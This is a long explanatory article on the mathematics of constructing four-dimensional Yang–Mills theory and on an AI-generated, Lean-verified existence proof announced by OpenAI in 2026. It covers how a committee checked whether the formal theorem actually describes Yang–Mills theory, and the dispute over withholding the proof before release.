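The construction begins with Wilson's lattice on a torus of fixed size, with spacing a = L⁻ᴺ for some whole number L. It divides the grid into blocks L sites wide and, for each pair of neighbouring blocks, combines the link matrices U into a single matrix V, which represents the average rotation from one block to the other. Balaban needed an averaging rule whose result stays inside the group and transforms correctly under gauge rotations. An ordinary average can leave the group. In SU(2), for example, the average of I and −I is the zero matrix.

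One then integrates over all the fine fields that have a given block average:

exp(−S₁(V)) = ∫ exp(−S₀(U)) dU, over all U with average V.

Here S₀ is Wilson's action. The effective action S₁ describes a coarser lattice with spacing La and gives the same total integral Z. After N such steps the spacing is 1, however fine the original lattice was.

The effective action is more complicated than Wilson's, and controlling it is most of the work. Balaban looked for the field with the least action among all the fine fields with average V, called the background field, and expanded around it. The main term is the action of the background field with a slightly changed coupling. The fluctuations contribute a bell-curve integral and smaller corrections. The calculation also requires a choice of gauge, which varies with position and length scale, as Jaffe and Witten explain.

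This is much harder in four dimensions than in three. In n dimensions, the sum over plaquettes in Wilson's action approximates a⁴⁻ⁿ times the Yang–Mills integral, and β has to compensate for this factor. In three dimensions, the effective squared coupling at spacing a is therefore g²a, which halves whenever the spacing halves. After twenty halvings it has fallen to about a millionth, and the short-distance theory is almost free. In four dimensions, the factor a⁴⁻ⁿ is 1, and the coupling weakens only through asymptotic freedom. By the formula for SU(3), a squared coupling of 1 at unit distance falls only to 0.34 after twenty halvings. Balaban therefore had to follow the coupling accurately through every step. Jaffe and Witten call his extension to four dimensions a qualitative breakthrough.

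The expansion around the background works only where the fluctuations are small. Configurations with a plaquette matrix far from the identity have very low weight, but a fine lattice has so many plaquettes that one cannot ignore such configurations. Dimock (2011), in *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban*, identifies Balaban's treatment of this problem as the characteristic feature of his method. After each step, Balaban divides the lattice into regions where the field is large and regions where it is small, then sums over all possible divisions. He uses the expansion in the small-field regions. Rough bounds are enough in the large-field regions because their low weight more than offsets the number of ways they can occur. In four dimensions, the terms left over from the large-field regions need their own renormalisation, and Balaban's last two papers, both from 1989, deal with this.

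The result is ultraviolet stability: after all N steps, the effective action on the unit lattice obeys bounds that do not depend on N. A related bound limits the total integral. Once one has subtracted the appropriate constants from the action,

exp(−C·volume) ≤ Z ≤ exp(C·volume),

with the same C for every lattice spacing. Dimock (2012) proves a bound of this kind for φ⁴ theory in three dimensions, where the result was already known, in order to demonstrate the method on a simpler model.

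### What ultraviolet stability leaves open

Chatterjee explains that proving that the effective theories converge is usually so hard that mathematicians settle for showing that a subsequence converges. This is the "weak existence" that Jaffe and Witten reject as a solution on its own.

Stability also gives no correlation functions. The average of an observable O is the integral of O·exp(−S) divided by Z, so computing it requires carrying O through all N averaging steps along with the action. One way is to replace S by S − hO for a small number h. The average of O is then the derivative of ln Z with respect to h at h = 0. This requires estimates that include the extra term and are uniform in the lattice spacing, but Balaban's estimates are for h = 0. Jaffe and Witten write that his results still need to be extended to the averages of gauge-invariant functions. Even in two dimensions, where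 the continuum Yang–Mills theory is known, Bringmann and colleagues write that it is unclear how the observables on Balaban's coarse lattice relate to those in the continuum.

Specialists also describe Balaban's four-dimensional result differently, probably because his papers are hard to check. Chatterjee writes that Balaban "famously established" ultraviolet stability in three and four dimensions, while Bringmann and colleagues credit him only with progress towards a proof in four dimensions. Dimock's exposition does not settle the matter because it covers φ⁴ theory in three dimensions, which has no gauge symmetry and whose coupling weakens faster than the one in four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory.

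### A construction without a lattice

A second approach supports Balaban's conclusion. In *Construction of YM4 with an infrared cutoff* (1992, in print 1993), Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor constructed correlation functions of the potential A itself for SU(2) in four dimensions. They removed the short-distance cutoff but kept an infrared cutoff, which limits long distances, for instance by confining the theory to a finite box.

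They rescaled A so that the commutator in F carries a factor g. Then

F² = F₂ + gF₃ + g²F₄,

where F₂, F₃ and F₄ contain products of two, three and four A's. If A is of size 1/g, all three terms are of size 1/g², and perturbation theory is useless because the interaction is as large as the free part. If A is only of size 1/√g, the terms are of sizes 1/g, 1/√g and 1, so the free part dominates when g is small. The task was to show that larger fields are rare.

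A momentum cutoff breaks gauge symmetry, so one has to add terms to the action to restore it. The most important is a multiple of g⁴A⁴, whose sign depends on the cutoff's shape. Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor used a cutoff that falls to one half, stays there over a long range of momenta, and then falls to zero. With this shape, the extra term suppresses fields much larger than 1/g. On Wilson's lattice, the compactness of the gauge group has a similar effect.

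The second stage uses the axial gauge, in which the time component A₀ is zero. The action then contains the square of the time derivative of A as a separate positive term. Together with a small stabilising term, it gives A² a typical size of about

∫ dp₀/(p₀² + g²p²) = π/(g|p|),

where p₀ is the time component of the momentum and p, roughly speaking, its spatial part. A is therefore usually of size 1/√g, as required. Where the field is small, they changed to a gauge better suited to perturbation theory.

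They could not use such a gauge from the start because of a problem Vladimir Gribov had discovered. In the usual gauges, several copies of the same physical field can satisfy the gauge condition, and the weight in the integral can become negative. Their shorter account, *Rigorous results on the ultraviolet limit of non-Abelian gauge theories* (1992), explains that this ruined the bounds they needed at high momenta.

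As a check, Magnen and colleagues proved that their correlation functions satisfy the Slavnov identities, relations that express gauge symmetry under infinitesimal rotations. They acknowledged that their paper outlines the convergence proofs without giving every detail and covers only fields in the simplest topological class, which excludes instantons. They did not construct gauge-invariant operators such as Tr F², which need further renormalisation, though they thought their methods could handle it. Nor did they prove the full set of Osterwalder–Schrader axioms or try to remove the infrared cutoff. The coupling grows with distance, and they had no solvable model around which to expand when it is strong.

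They regarded Balaban's programme as the only completed rigorous one on the problem, but warned that its consistency was very difficult to check because the argument is spread over many papers. The agreement between two different methods is good evidence that the short-distance theory behaves as physicists expected. However, neither method produced the gauge-invariant correlation functions that the Millennium problem requires. Balaban proved gauge-invariant bounds but did not construct correlation functions, and those that Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor constructed depend on the gauge.

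### Building the measure from a random process

More recently, mathematicians have revived a proposal that Giorgio Parisi and Yongshi Wu made in 1981, known as stochastic quantisation. One lets the field evolve in an additional, fictitious time t according to

∂A/∂t = −∇S(A) + ξ.

The first term pushes the field towards lower action, and ξ is random noise, independent at every point and moment. For a system with finitely many variables and noise of the right strength, this evolution leaves the distribution proportional to exp(−S) unchanged. One can therefore try to define the Yang–Mills measure as the distribution that the evolution leaves unchanged. Parisi and Wu hoped to avoid fixing a gauge in advance, because one can adjust the gauge as the field evolves.

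Ajay Chandra, Ilya Chevyrev, Martin Hairer and Hao Shen defined solutions to this equation first in two dimensions and then in three, in *Stochastic quantisation of Yang-Mills-Higgs in 3D* (2022). Both results hold only for short times. Bringmann and colleagues point out that the solution might still become infinite after a finite time, and that a measure describing the long-run behaviour requires a solution that exists for all time.

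φ⁴ theory does not have this difficulty, because its equation contains a term −φ³ that pulls large fields back. The simpler equation y′ = −y³ shows how strong this effect is: its solutions satisfy |y(t)| ≤ 1/√(2t), however large y was at the start. The Yang–Mills action does not change under gauge rotations, so nothing pulls the field back in those directions. For the pure theory in two dimensions, Chevyrev and Shen proved in 2023 that the evolution continues for all time, but they relied on estimates for the Yang–Mills measure, which mathematicians had already constructed by other means.

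Bringmann and colleagues posted the first construction of a new gauge theory by this method on 3 November 2026, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. They built the measure for a non-abelian gauge field coupled to a Higgs field on a two-dimensional torus. Choosing the axial gauge does not make this model solvable, because the interaction with the Higgs field remains. Jaffe and Witten had written that extending all the results on the abelian Higgs model to the non-abelian case would be a "qualitative advance", even in two dimensions. The new paper achieves part of this, since it constructs the measure but does not prove a mass gap.

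The method does not extend to four dimensions, for the same reason that Balaban found them hard. The existing theory of such equations applies only if the non-linear terms weaken as a power of the distance at small scales, so that the solution there looks like that of a linear equation with a finite number of corrections. In four dimensions, a proof would have to rely on asymptotic freedom, which weakens these terms only logarithmically.

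### Where matters stood in mid-2026

In 2018 Chatterjee wrote that nobody had constructed a continuum limit of a lattice gauge theory above two dimensions and shown that its Wilson loops behave non-trivially. The recent work that Bringmann and colleagues review does not change this for four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. Much of it concerns two dimensions, including *A PDE approach to the 2D Yang-Mills measure* (2026) and *A variational approach for the 2D Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure* (2026). Chatterjee proved that a simplified SU(2) lattice theory with a Higgs field has a continuum limit in every dimension from two upwards if the coupling goes to zero fast enough. But the limit is a free field, so in four dimensions it does not meet the requirement that the theory be non-trivial.

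The manuscripts *A Constructive Proof of Existence and Mass Gap for Pure SU(3) Yang-Mills* (2025) and *Reflection-Positive Construction of a Four-Dimensional SU(N) Yang-Mills Theory with Mass Gap* (2026) claimed much more, with titles that said they had solved the problem. Bringmann and colleagues mention neither in their literature review, and there is no sign that specialists accepted either proof.

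Few people were working on the problem. According to 4 gravitons, most physicists did not know enough mathematics, most mathematicians did not know enough physics, and the problem seemed too hard to build a career on. The physicist Michael Douglas, who later served on the committee that reviewed OpenAI's proof, had followed progress for twenty years and reported on it for the Clay Mathematics Institute. AI made the problem more tempting. The mathematicians Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made their own attempt with AI and posted it online unfinished.

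In mid-2026, a solution along Balaban's lines still needed these steps:

1. **A proof of stability that others could check.** The four-dimensional argument was spread over many papers, and specialists did not agree on how much it had established.
2. **Convergence.** Stability gave at best a limit along a subsequence of lattices, and nobody had proved that such a limit had the required properties.
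3. **Gauge-invariant correlation functions.** Someone had to renormalise operators such as Tr F² and carry them through every averaging step.
4. **The remaining axioms.** Reflection positivity carries over from Wilson's lattice, but the symmetry under four-dimensional rotations and the bounds on products of many fields needed proof.
5. **Agreement with perturbation theory at short distances.** Balaban had followed the coupling in the effective action. The correlation functions themselves also had to show asymptotic freedom, and the theory needed a stress tensor and an operator product expansion.
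6. **The infinite-volume limit.** As the box grows, the coupling at the largest distances leaves the range in which an expansion in small fields works.
7. **A mass gap uniform in the volume.** For four-dimensional non-commutative theories, mathematicians had proved a gap only on lattices at strong coupling, far from the continuum limit.

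## What did OpenAI announce, and how does the proof work?

OpenAI announced the existence theorem as part of a larger claim. Its page *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October 2026, presents "three new discoveries" in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. The third is headed "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". None of the page's headings mentions Yang–Mills theory or the Millennium problem.

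DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article published the next day, summarises the physics claim as a series of existence proofs by an internal model, first for pure Yang–Mills theory, then for QCD, and finally for a unified theory that would describe the Standard Model at very short distances. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* also calls the existence of Yang–Mills theory a "subproblem" of the larger result.

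According to DoNews, OpenAI had answered only half of Yang's question. In 2019, Yang recalled that he and Mills had found a serious flaw in their theory in 1954: it seemed to require charged particles with no mass, which nobody had ever seen. They published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had done a similar calculation earlier but did not publish it because of the same flaw. Proving that the theory exists does not resolve Yang's difficulty, which for the pure theory requires a proof of the mass gap. 4 gravitons describes existence as just the first step of the Millennium problem.

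### The release

OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. It approached David Gross, one of the discoverers of asymptotic freedom, about the physics result, and he formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee members had neither expected nor asked for the claim.

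The material consists of informal proofs, written for human readers, and Lean files. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, put the manuscript at 1,147 pages. The committee began with the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues hoped to release that proof the following week. They had reported on this first submission by 25 November, when they released everything else they had received and marked each item as unassessed. The Lean and informal proofs are now in the GitHub account yang-mills-group.

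OpenAI has said little about how it obtained the result. 4 gravitons mentions only a rough timeline from OpenAI, which places the result before Sussman and Alpöge posted their attempt in a public GitHub repository. The repository's name describes it as an experiment with large language models. If the timeline is right, OpenAI's model cannot have used the posted files. But the posting date does not show when Sussman and Alpöge began.

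### The theorem

The committee's statements of 3 and 25 November establish that the theorem concerns pure Yang–Mills theory and that Lean has checked its proof. Douglas and colleagues add that the submission passed the stronger tests they had to write.

These two statements do not specify the gauge groups, the space, the regularisation, the observables or the kind of limit. Readers have to check the Lean files for these details, because an "existence" proof could be a construction for SU(2) on a torus or one for every compact simple group on R⁴.

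An existence theorem of this kind has roughly the following form:

For every group G in a certain class, there is a Yang–Mills theory with gauge group G that satisfies certain axioms.

The opening words determine which groups the theorem covers. The axioms constrain the space. For example, the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms require symmetry under all four-dimensional rotations, which a torus lacks, so a theorem about a torus has to use a modified list of axioms.

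The last condition is harder to formalise, and there are two natural ways to do it. One is to define a Yang–Mills theory as a limit of Wilson's lattice theories, which makes the regularisation and the type of limit part of the theorem. The other is to define it by its behaviour, as Jaffe and Witten do when they ask for agreement with asymptotic freedom at short distances. The proof may then use a lattice, but the statement of the theorem need not mention one.

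If the theorem mentions a limit, its exact wording matters. Suppose Aₙ is the average of some observable on the n-th lattice in a sequence of increasingly fine lattices. The theorem might state that Aₙ converges to A, or only that some subsequence does. In Lean's mathematical library, the usual term for ordinary convergence is "Tendsto". The weaker statement applies the same term to a subsequence selected by a strictly increasing function.

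A formal theorem can also be weaker than the construction behind it. If a Lean theorem establishes only that a theory with property P exists, a later proof that relies on that theorem alone can use no other property of the theory. The construction may have many other properties, but someone has to state and prove them separately. So a submission can pass tests even when its original theorem was too weak to guarantee that it would.

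### What a lattice proof has to do

Douglas and colleagues write that the construction rests on earlier work that OpenAI's material does not properly credit. In their statement of 25 November, they do not name this work or describe the steps of the proof. Balaban's programme is an obvious candidate, but it is unclear from the statement whether the proof follows it, or even starts from a lattice. Some of the proof must be new, because nobody had previously constructed a four-dimensional continuum theory and shown it to be Yang–Mills theory.

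The lattice is the route on which mathematicians had done the most groundwork, and one can say what any proof along it has to achieve. The starting point is Wilson's theory on a fine grid in a box of fixed size. The first task is to control the coupling through every change of scale. Suppose each step makes the lattice L times coarser, and let gₖ be the coupling after k steps. Then

1/gₖ₊₁² = 1/gₖ² − 2b₀ ln L − c gₖ² + …,

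where the first correction, 2b₀ ln L, comes from the one-loop formula for asymptotic freedom and c is a constant from the next order. If j steps remain and j is large, gₖ² is approximately 1/(2b₀ j ln L), so it is proportional to 1/j.

Leaving out the term c gₖ² would therefore cause an error proportional to 1/j at each step. These errors add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound as the starting lattice gets finer. The terms after c gₖ² are proportional to 1/j² or smaller, so their sum stays finite. A proof therefore has to calculate the change in the coupling to second order, but only needs to bound the remaining terms.

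Large fields are the next difficulty. In a box of side 1, there are L⁴ʲ blocks when j steps remain. An expansion in small fields works in a block only if the action there stays well below 1/gₖ², which is about 2b₀ j ln L. A block just above this limit has a weight of at least about exp(−1/gₖ²), or L to the power −2b₀j. For SU(3), 2b₀ is 0.14, so multiplying the number of blocks by this weight gives about L to the power 3.86j. A finer lattice therefore contains more blocks with large fields, even though a large field is less likely in each block.

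In three dimensions, the same estimate gives the opposite result because 1/gₖ² grows like Lʲ, and a weight of roughly exp(−Lʲ) is more than enough to offset the number of blocks, L³ʲ. A four-dimensional proof cannot show that large fields are absent from the fine lattices, so it has to show that their effects stay local and that one can absorb the growing part of those effects into the constants and the coupling in the action.

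The third task is to take the continuum limit. Let Aₙ now be the average of an observable on a lattice with spacing L⁻ⁿ. A bound on Aₙ guarantees only that some subsequence converges. The whole sequence converges if the differences |Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ| have a finite sum, but it may not if they only shrink to zero. For example, sin(ln n) changes by at most 1/n at each step, yet it keeps moving between −1 and 1, so different subsequences approach different limits.

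This matters for Yang–Mills theory because the squared coupling on the finest lattice, g₀², is proportional to 1/n. A bound proportional to g₀² on how much one more refinement changes the average would leave convergence open, while a bound proportional to g₀⁴, or 1/n², would prove it.

The limit must then satisfy the axioms, including symmetry under all rotations, but the lattice is symmetric only under rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. There is a simple reason to expect the full symmetry to return. As the lattice becomes finer, terms in the effective action of dimension higher than 4 fade because they carry positive powers of the spacing a, while terms of dimension 4 do not fade. Gauge symmetry allows dimension-4 terms of the form Tr FᵢⱼFₖₗ. Reflecting one axis changes the sign of a term such as Tr F₁₂F₃₄, so lattice symmetry rules it out. Only the squares Tr Fᵢⱼ² remain, and they must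 all have the same coefficient because rotations by 90 degrees exchange the coordinate planes. Their sum is the Yang–Mills action, which is symmetric under every rotation.

The first terms that distinguish the directions of the lattice have dimension 6 and carry a factor a². Turning this argument into a proof requires showing that the effective action is a sum of such local terms with a small remainder, and that the same holds when one inserts observables such as Tr F² into the integral.

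## How was it checked that the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory?

Lean verified the proof, but people still had to judge whether the formal statement means what the announcement claimed, because mathematicians had no agreed definition of quantum Yang–Mills theory. The committee led by David Gross examined this question and published its conclusion on the pure theory about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

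### How a correct proof can prove too little

Consider a theorem with this wording:

For every compact simple group G, there is a theory T that satisfies the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms.

The theorem's condition on T does not involve G, so a single free scalar field, which contains no gauge field, would prove the theorem for every group. The theorem therefore does not establish that Yang–Mills theory exists.

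One might try to exclude free fields by adding a condition. All the correlation functions of a free field φ reduce to products of its two-point function D(x−y) = ⟨φ(x)φ(y)⟩, so one could require that those of T do not reduce in this way. A free field can get round this too. Let φ have mass m, and take as the field of the theory T not φ itself but

O = φ² − ⟨φ²⟩,

where the subtraction removes an infinite constant. Pairing off the φ's in all possible ways gives

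⟨O(x)O(y)O(z)⟩ = 8 D(x−y) D(y−z) D(z−x).

This is not zero, whereas it would be zero for a free field with average zero, so T passes. T also satisfies the axioms and, because O creates particles in pairs, has a mass gap of 2m. But its particles never interact. A formal version of the Millennium problem with only these conditions would therefore be true for a reason unrelated to gluons.

People who have tried to write the real problem in Lean have run into the same trouble. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a page in Lean's package registry, lists several faults in one project's Yang–Mills statement. The statement stores the potential A and the curvature F separately, so F need not equal dA + A∧A. Its Lie algebra, the set of infinitesimal rotations to which the values of A belong, has no bracket, so the commutator that makes the field interact with itself is missing. The group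 meant to represent the symmetries of spacetime can be any group and has no connection with the Hamiltonian. As a result, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence statement.

A formal statement can also go wrong in the other direction. The same project's version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, allows any choice, including zero, for a map that the geometry should determine. According to Reservoir, fixing a different fault in the statement would make it false.

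The names in a Lean file can make a weak statement look strong. In *New Member*, a post on the Lean community's chat forum, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of Lean as a proof of both existence and the mass gap. He described the code as free of added axioms and of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. His main theorem asserts that there are a Hilbert space, a gauge field and a number Δ that satisfy conditions including one named "is_pure_su3_ym". The meaning of that condition depends only on its definition, not its name, and Lean would accept the proof even if everything satisfied the definition.

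### What a reader has to check

One can judge what a theorem means without following its proof. This requires reading the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on down to Lean's standard mathematical library. That can be a lot of work, but much less than following 1,147 pages of argument.

This explains how the committee could endorse a proof that its members did not fully understand. According to a Russian news report of 12 November (Antipov 2026, *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*), they used OpenAI's own model Astra to study the code and admitted that their understanding was incomplete. Relying on Astra could not have let a false step into the proof, because Lean checks the steps. But it could have misled them about the definitions, which people most need to read for themselves because a plausible but wrong explanation of them would affect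 the verdict.

Antipov adds that the committee checked the statements, the dependencies and whether the code works. A dependency here is anything the theorem relies on, including unproved assumptions. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. An ordinary mathematical proof in Lean uses at most three standard axioms. If someone had added Balaban's stability bounds as an axiom, for example, they would appear on the list.

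The command does not detect assumptions written into the theorem itself. For example, a theorem of the form "If the effective actions satisfy these bounds, then the theory exists" can have a complete proof with no extra axioms, even though the hard part, proving the bounds, has not been done. One has to read the theorem's statement to find such a condition.

Physicists who use Lean have begun to make such checks routine. A project on Seiberg–Witten theory, also listed on Reservoir, keeps its physical hypotheses in a separate file and justifies them in an accompanying paper. Its audit includes a fixed list of axioms, a program that compares quotations in the paper with the Lean source, and 278 numerical checks. The numerical checks are useful because a wrong definition often gives a wrong number, even when every theorem about it is correct.

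### The committee and its four statements

Each of OpenAI's three announced discoveries had a team of shepherds. According to DoNews, their job was to understand and verify the proofs, write readable explanations, check which earlier work the proofs cited, and decide how to release the material.

The choice of Gross to lead the physics team puzzled some observers, since he is not known for rigorous mathematics. To 4 gravitons, it looked like an attempt to get the approval of an eminent theoretical physicist. But Gross appointed people with the relevant expertise, including Douglas and Jaffe. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the problem, so he was unusually well placed to recognise what it was meant to exclude. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically able physicists, though 4 gravitons knew of no direct connection between them and this problem.

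The committee issued its first statement in late October through the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, where Gross works. In it, the members said they should check the material carefully before distributing it.

In the second, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean files matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal proof. They attached a list of their rules and procedures, and promised to give a full day's notice before releasing anything produced by a language model.

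According to Antipov (2026), *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, the assessment followed on 10 November. It was positive but left several questions open. The third statement, issued between those of 3 and 25 November, probably accompanied it. The fourth, issued on 25 November, gives the committee's own summary of its findings and changes its policy on releasing material.

### A theorem that was a bit too weak

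The committee's main finding was that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak", in the words of Douglas and colleagues, to identify the theory as Yang–Mills. They then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. So the construction had the further properties that the tests required, but OpenAI's first theorem had not stated them.

Douglas and colleagues do not describe the individual tests in their statement. We can still infer what the tests need to exclude, because the official description requires operators like Tr F² whose correlation functions agree with asymptotic freedom at short distances. Several theories other than Yang–Mills nearly meet this requirement, and each shows why a plausible test might be too weak. The examples below illustrate the difficulty, but the committee may have chosen different tests.

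The simplest such theory is a set of free photons. Switching off the interaction in SU(2) Yang–Mills theory leaves three independent copies of the electromagnetic field, one for each dimension of the group. For SU(3) there are eight. Adding up F² over the copies gives an operator O that looks much like Tr F². Its correlation functions do not reduce to products of its two-point function, for the same reason as those of φ² above. But its two-point function is exactly proportional to 1/r⁸. In Yang–Mills theory the two-point function has an additional factor g⁴(r), which goes to zero like 1/ln²(1/r²Λ²) as r shrinks, so a test for this logarithm would exclude free photons.

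A test that involves only pairs of points cannot identify Yang–Mills theory, however precise it is, because a different theory can pass it. Any two-point function that satisfies the axioms defines a generalised free field, a theory in which one obtains all the higher correlation functions by pairing off the points and multiplying. One can build such a field from the exact two-point function of Tr F² in Yang–Mills theory, with the vacuum average subtracted. This field has no interaction, yet it satisfies the axioms, has the right logarithm at short distances, and has the same energy gap, if there is one, as the states that Tr F² creates.

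With four points one can do better. Subtract from the four-point function everything that comes from pairing off the points, and call the remainder the connected part. For a generalised free field it is zero. For an operator that is a sum over D independent copies of the same field, the connected part is D times that of a single copy, and so is the two-point function. Dividing the connected part by the square of the two-point function gives

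D/D² = 1/D

times the value for a single copy. This ratio does not depend on how one normalises the operator. Asymptotic freedom implies that in Yang–Mills theory it should approach the free-photon value at short distances, which is a third of the single-photon value for SU(2) and an eighth for SU(3). A test of this kind would exclude the generalised free field and count the gluons as well. Even so, SO(7) and the symplectic group Sp(3) both have 21 dimensions, so one would need something finer to tell them apart.

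For the alternative definition, as a limit of Wilson's lattice theories, the danger is a badly chosen sequence of couplings. If g₀² falls as fast as the lattice spacing a, the running-coupling formula becomes

1/g²(r) = 1/a + b₀ ln(a²/r²).

As the lattice spacing a shrinks, the first term grows much faster than the logarithm falls, so g(r) goes to zero at every fixed distance, leaving free photons. If g₀ stays fixed at a large value, the correlation length shrinks with the lattice, and the correlations between separate points vanish. Both sequences consist of Wilson theories, so a definition of this type must require that the interaction at some fixed distance does not vanish in the limit.

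According to Antipov, OpenAI's construction starts from a lattice, so the committee may have been able to use this kind of test. Whichever tests it used, the statement supports a fairly strong conclusion: a group that included one of the two people who wrote the official description found the original theorem inadequate, demanded more, and was satisfied. Whether the stronger tests are strong enough is still a matter of human judgement, which other specialists can now examine because the Lean files are public.

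### Credit for earlier work

Douglas and colleagues also criticize OpenAI's material for not properly crediting the earlier work behind the construction. This criticism does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect how the achievement should be described. To judge how much of the proof is new, readers need to know which estimates the model found and which it took from the literature. Credit also matters because recognition was most of the reward for the few people who worked on the problem when it offered little prospect of a career.

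OpenAI had faced this complaint before. In May 2026 the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that an earlier OpenAI proof contained ideas very similar to ones in the literature, without credit. She said that a human who knew of such results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice". On 6 October OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. It announced the Yang–Mills result twenty days later. Antipov reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model had produced the first version of that proof in September. Much of the manuscript may therefore predate the promise, but the company still had time to correct the citations before handing the material over.

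### Should the committee have withheld the proof?

The committee held the first submission for about two weeks and the rest for a month. Many mathematicians objected, most prominently the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study.

This group began when OpenAI asked some mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They set up an independent body instead, and its members are unpaid. It has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Wood, and Martin Hairer, who has worked on constructing Yang–Mills theory from random processes. Edward Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem with Arthur Jaffe, is also a member, so he and Jaffe belonged to groups that disagreed about the release.

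In September the group had asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's resulting recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), start from the norm that authors should understand a proof, verify it and take responsibility for it. AGMAI also asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

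The advisory group opposed withholding the proof while the committee tried to understand and verify it, although the September norms might be read as supporting the committee. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, quoted the group's request for immediate release. The group expressed great respect for the committee's members but argued that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which by its own account was complete, so the group saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

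This last argument was too quick. The Lean version was complete, but its theorem was too weak to support the announcement. That was a scientific reason to examine it before treating the claim as established. Douglas and colleagues likewise write that for a problem like Yang–Mills, the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They cite the weak theorem and the missing credit as evidence that a check before release is valuable. They favour a short, fixed-length hold so that readers receive the material with an account of what it establishes. They compare this to the preprint server arXiv, whose moderators hold submissions for a few days, but say that their own questions are harder and need more time.

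They also gave a reason of principle: they wanted a policy that they could apply to anyone who approached them with an unsolicited claim.

The weak theorem shows that someone had to check the material, but not that the check had to be private. Specialists in Lean and in constructive field theory could have read the definitions at the same time as the committee, and some might have found the problem sooner. People whose work was used in the proof without credit could have pointed this out. The comparison with arXiv is also imperfect because OpenAI had already announced the result. For two weeks, the public had the strong claim without the theorem that would have shown it was overstated. Holding back the proof makes more sense if the announcement is held back too.

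Publishing everything also has a drawback. When OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship (AHM 2026). A large set of unexplained proofs leaves outsiders to do the sorting and attribution that authors normally do. That is a reason to label and explain the files, which can be done after they are public.

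Lausson reported that pressure on the committee grew in early November, and it decided to publish the Lean proof first and the long informal manuscript later. According to Antipov, the committee had published material for others to study by 12 November.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues changed their policy. They still thought a short hold was a good idea, but accepted that the group applying such a rule should not set it. They want physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably under a professional society. Until that happens, they will not delay any release, including future material from OpenAI. That day they published the remaining OpenAI material, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they already knew about.

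The same evening, theHigherGeometer quoted a reader's objections to the part about the Standard Model. The committee's favourable verdict covers only the pure Yang–Mills theorem, and the committee plans to recruit more experts to assess the rest. It has also received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. The submitters can publish whenever they like, and the committee will publish its assessment of any submission it decides to review.

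## Which parts of the official problem does the theorem settle?

The committee was satisfied that OpenAI's theory is Yang–Mills theory, but that conclusion settles only some of the seven requirements in the official description. The theorem clearly meets the requirement that the theory be non-trivial and clearly leaves the mass gap open. Whether it meets the other five depends on details of the theorem.

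Two accounts of the committee's work help with those details. The statement of 25 November by Douglas and colleagues is first-hand but short, and does not go through the requirements. Antipov's news report of 12 November summarises the committee's assessment second-hand, but has more on the limits. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that neither account settles the point, so a reader has to check the wording of the Lean theorem, which is public.

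| Requirement | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every compact simple gauge group | Unconfirmed, but likely | Neither Douglas and colleagues nor Antipov mention a restriction to particular groups |
| 2. All of R⁴ | Probably met | Antipov reports that the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit is unproved, which suggests that a limit exists |
| 3. Non-trivial | Met | The theory passed the committee's tests for being Yang–Mills |
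| 4. Axioms | Probably met | The committee judged the existence part solved, according to Antipov; rotations and clustering are the points to check |
| 5. Local operators | Probably met at least in part | The committee's tests; how many operators they cover is unconfirmed |
| 6. Short-distance behaviour | Probably met at least in part | The same tests; the order of agreement with perturbation theory is unconfirmed |
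| 7. Mass gap | Not met | Antipov reports that it remains open |

Requirement 3, non-triviality, needs little discussion, because a theory of free photons is not Yang–Mills theory. Non-triviality also implies a small part of requirement 7, that the mass m is finite. An interacting theory has states other than the vacuum, and they have positive energy, so the gap cannot be infinite, though it could still be zero.

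### From a box to R⁴

According to Antipov, the committee concluded that OpenAI's model had rigorously constructed quantum Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional spacetime. This could mean a four-dimensional torus rather than R⁴. Antipov gives better evidence for R⁴ later in his report, where he notes that the work does not establish that the infinite-volume limit is unique. If OpenAI had constructed the theory only on a torus of fixed size, the obvious caveat would have been that nobody had taken that limit at all. The natural reading is that some sequence of growing boxes leads to a theory on R⁴ and another sequence might lead to a different one, though this is an inference from one sentence in a news report.

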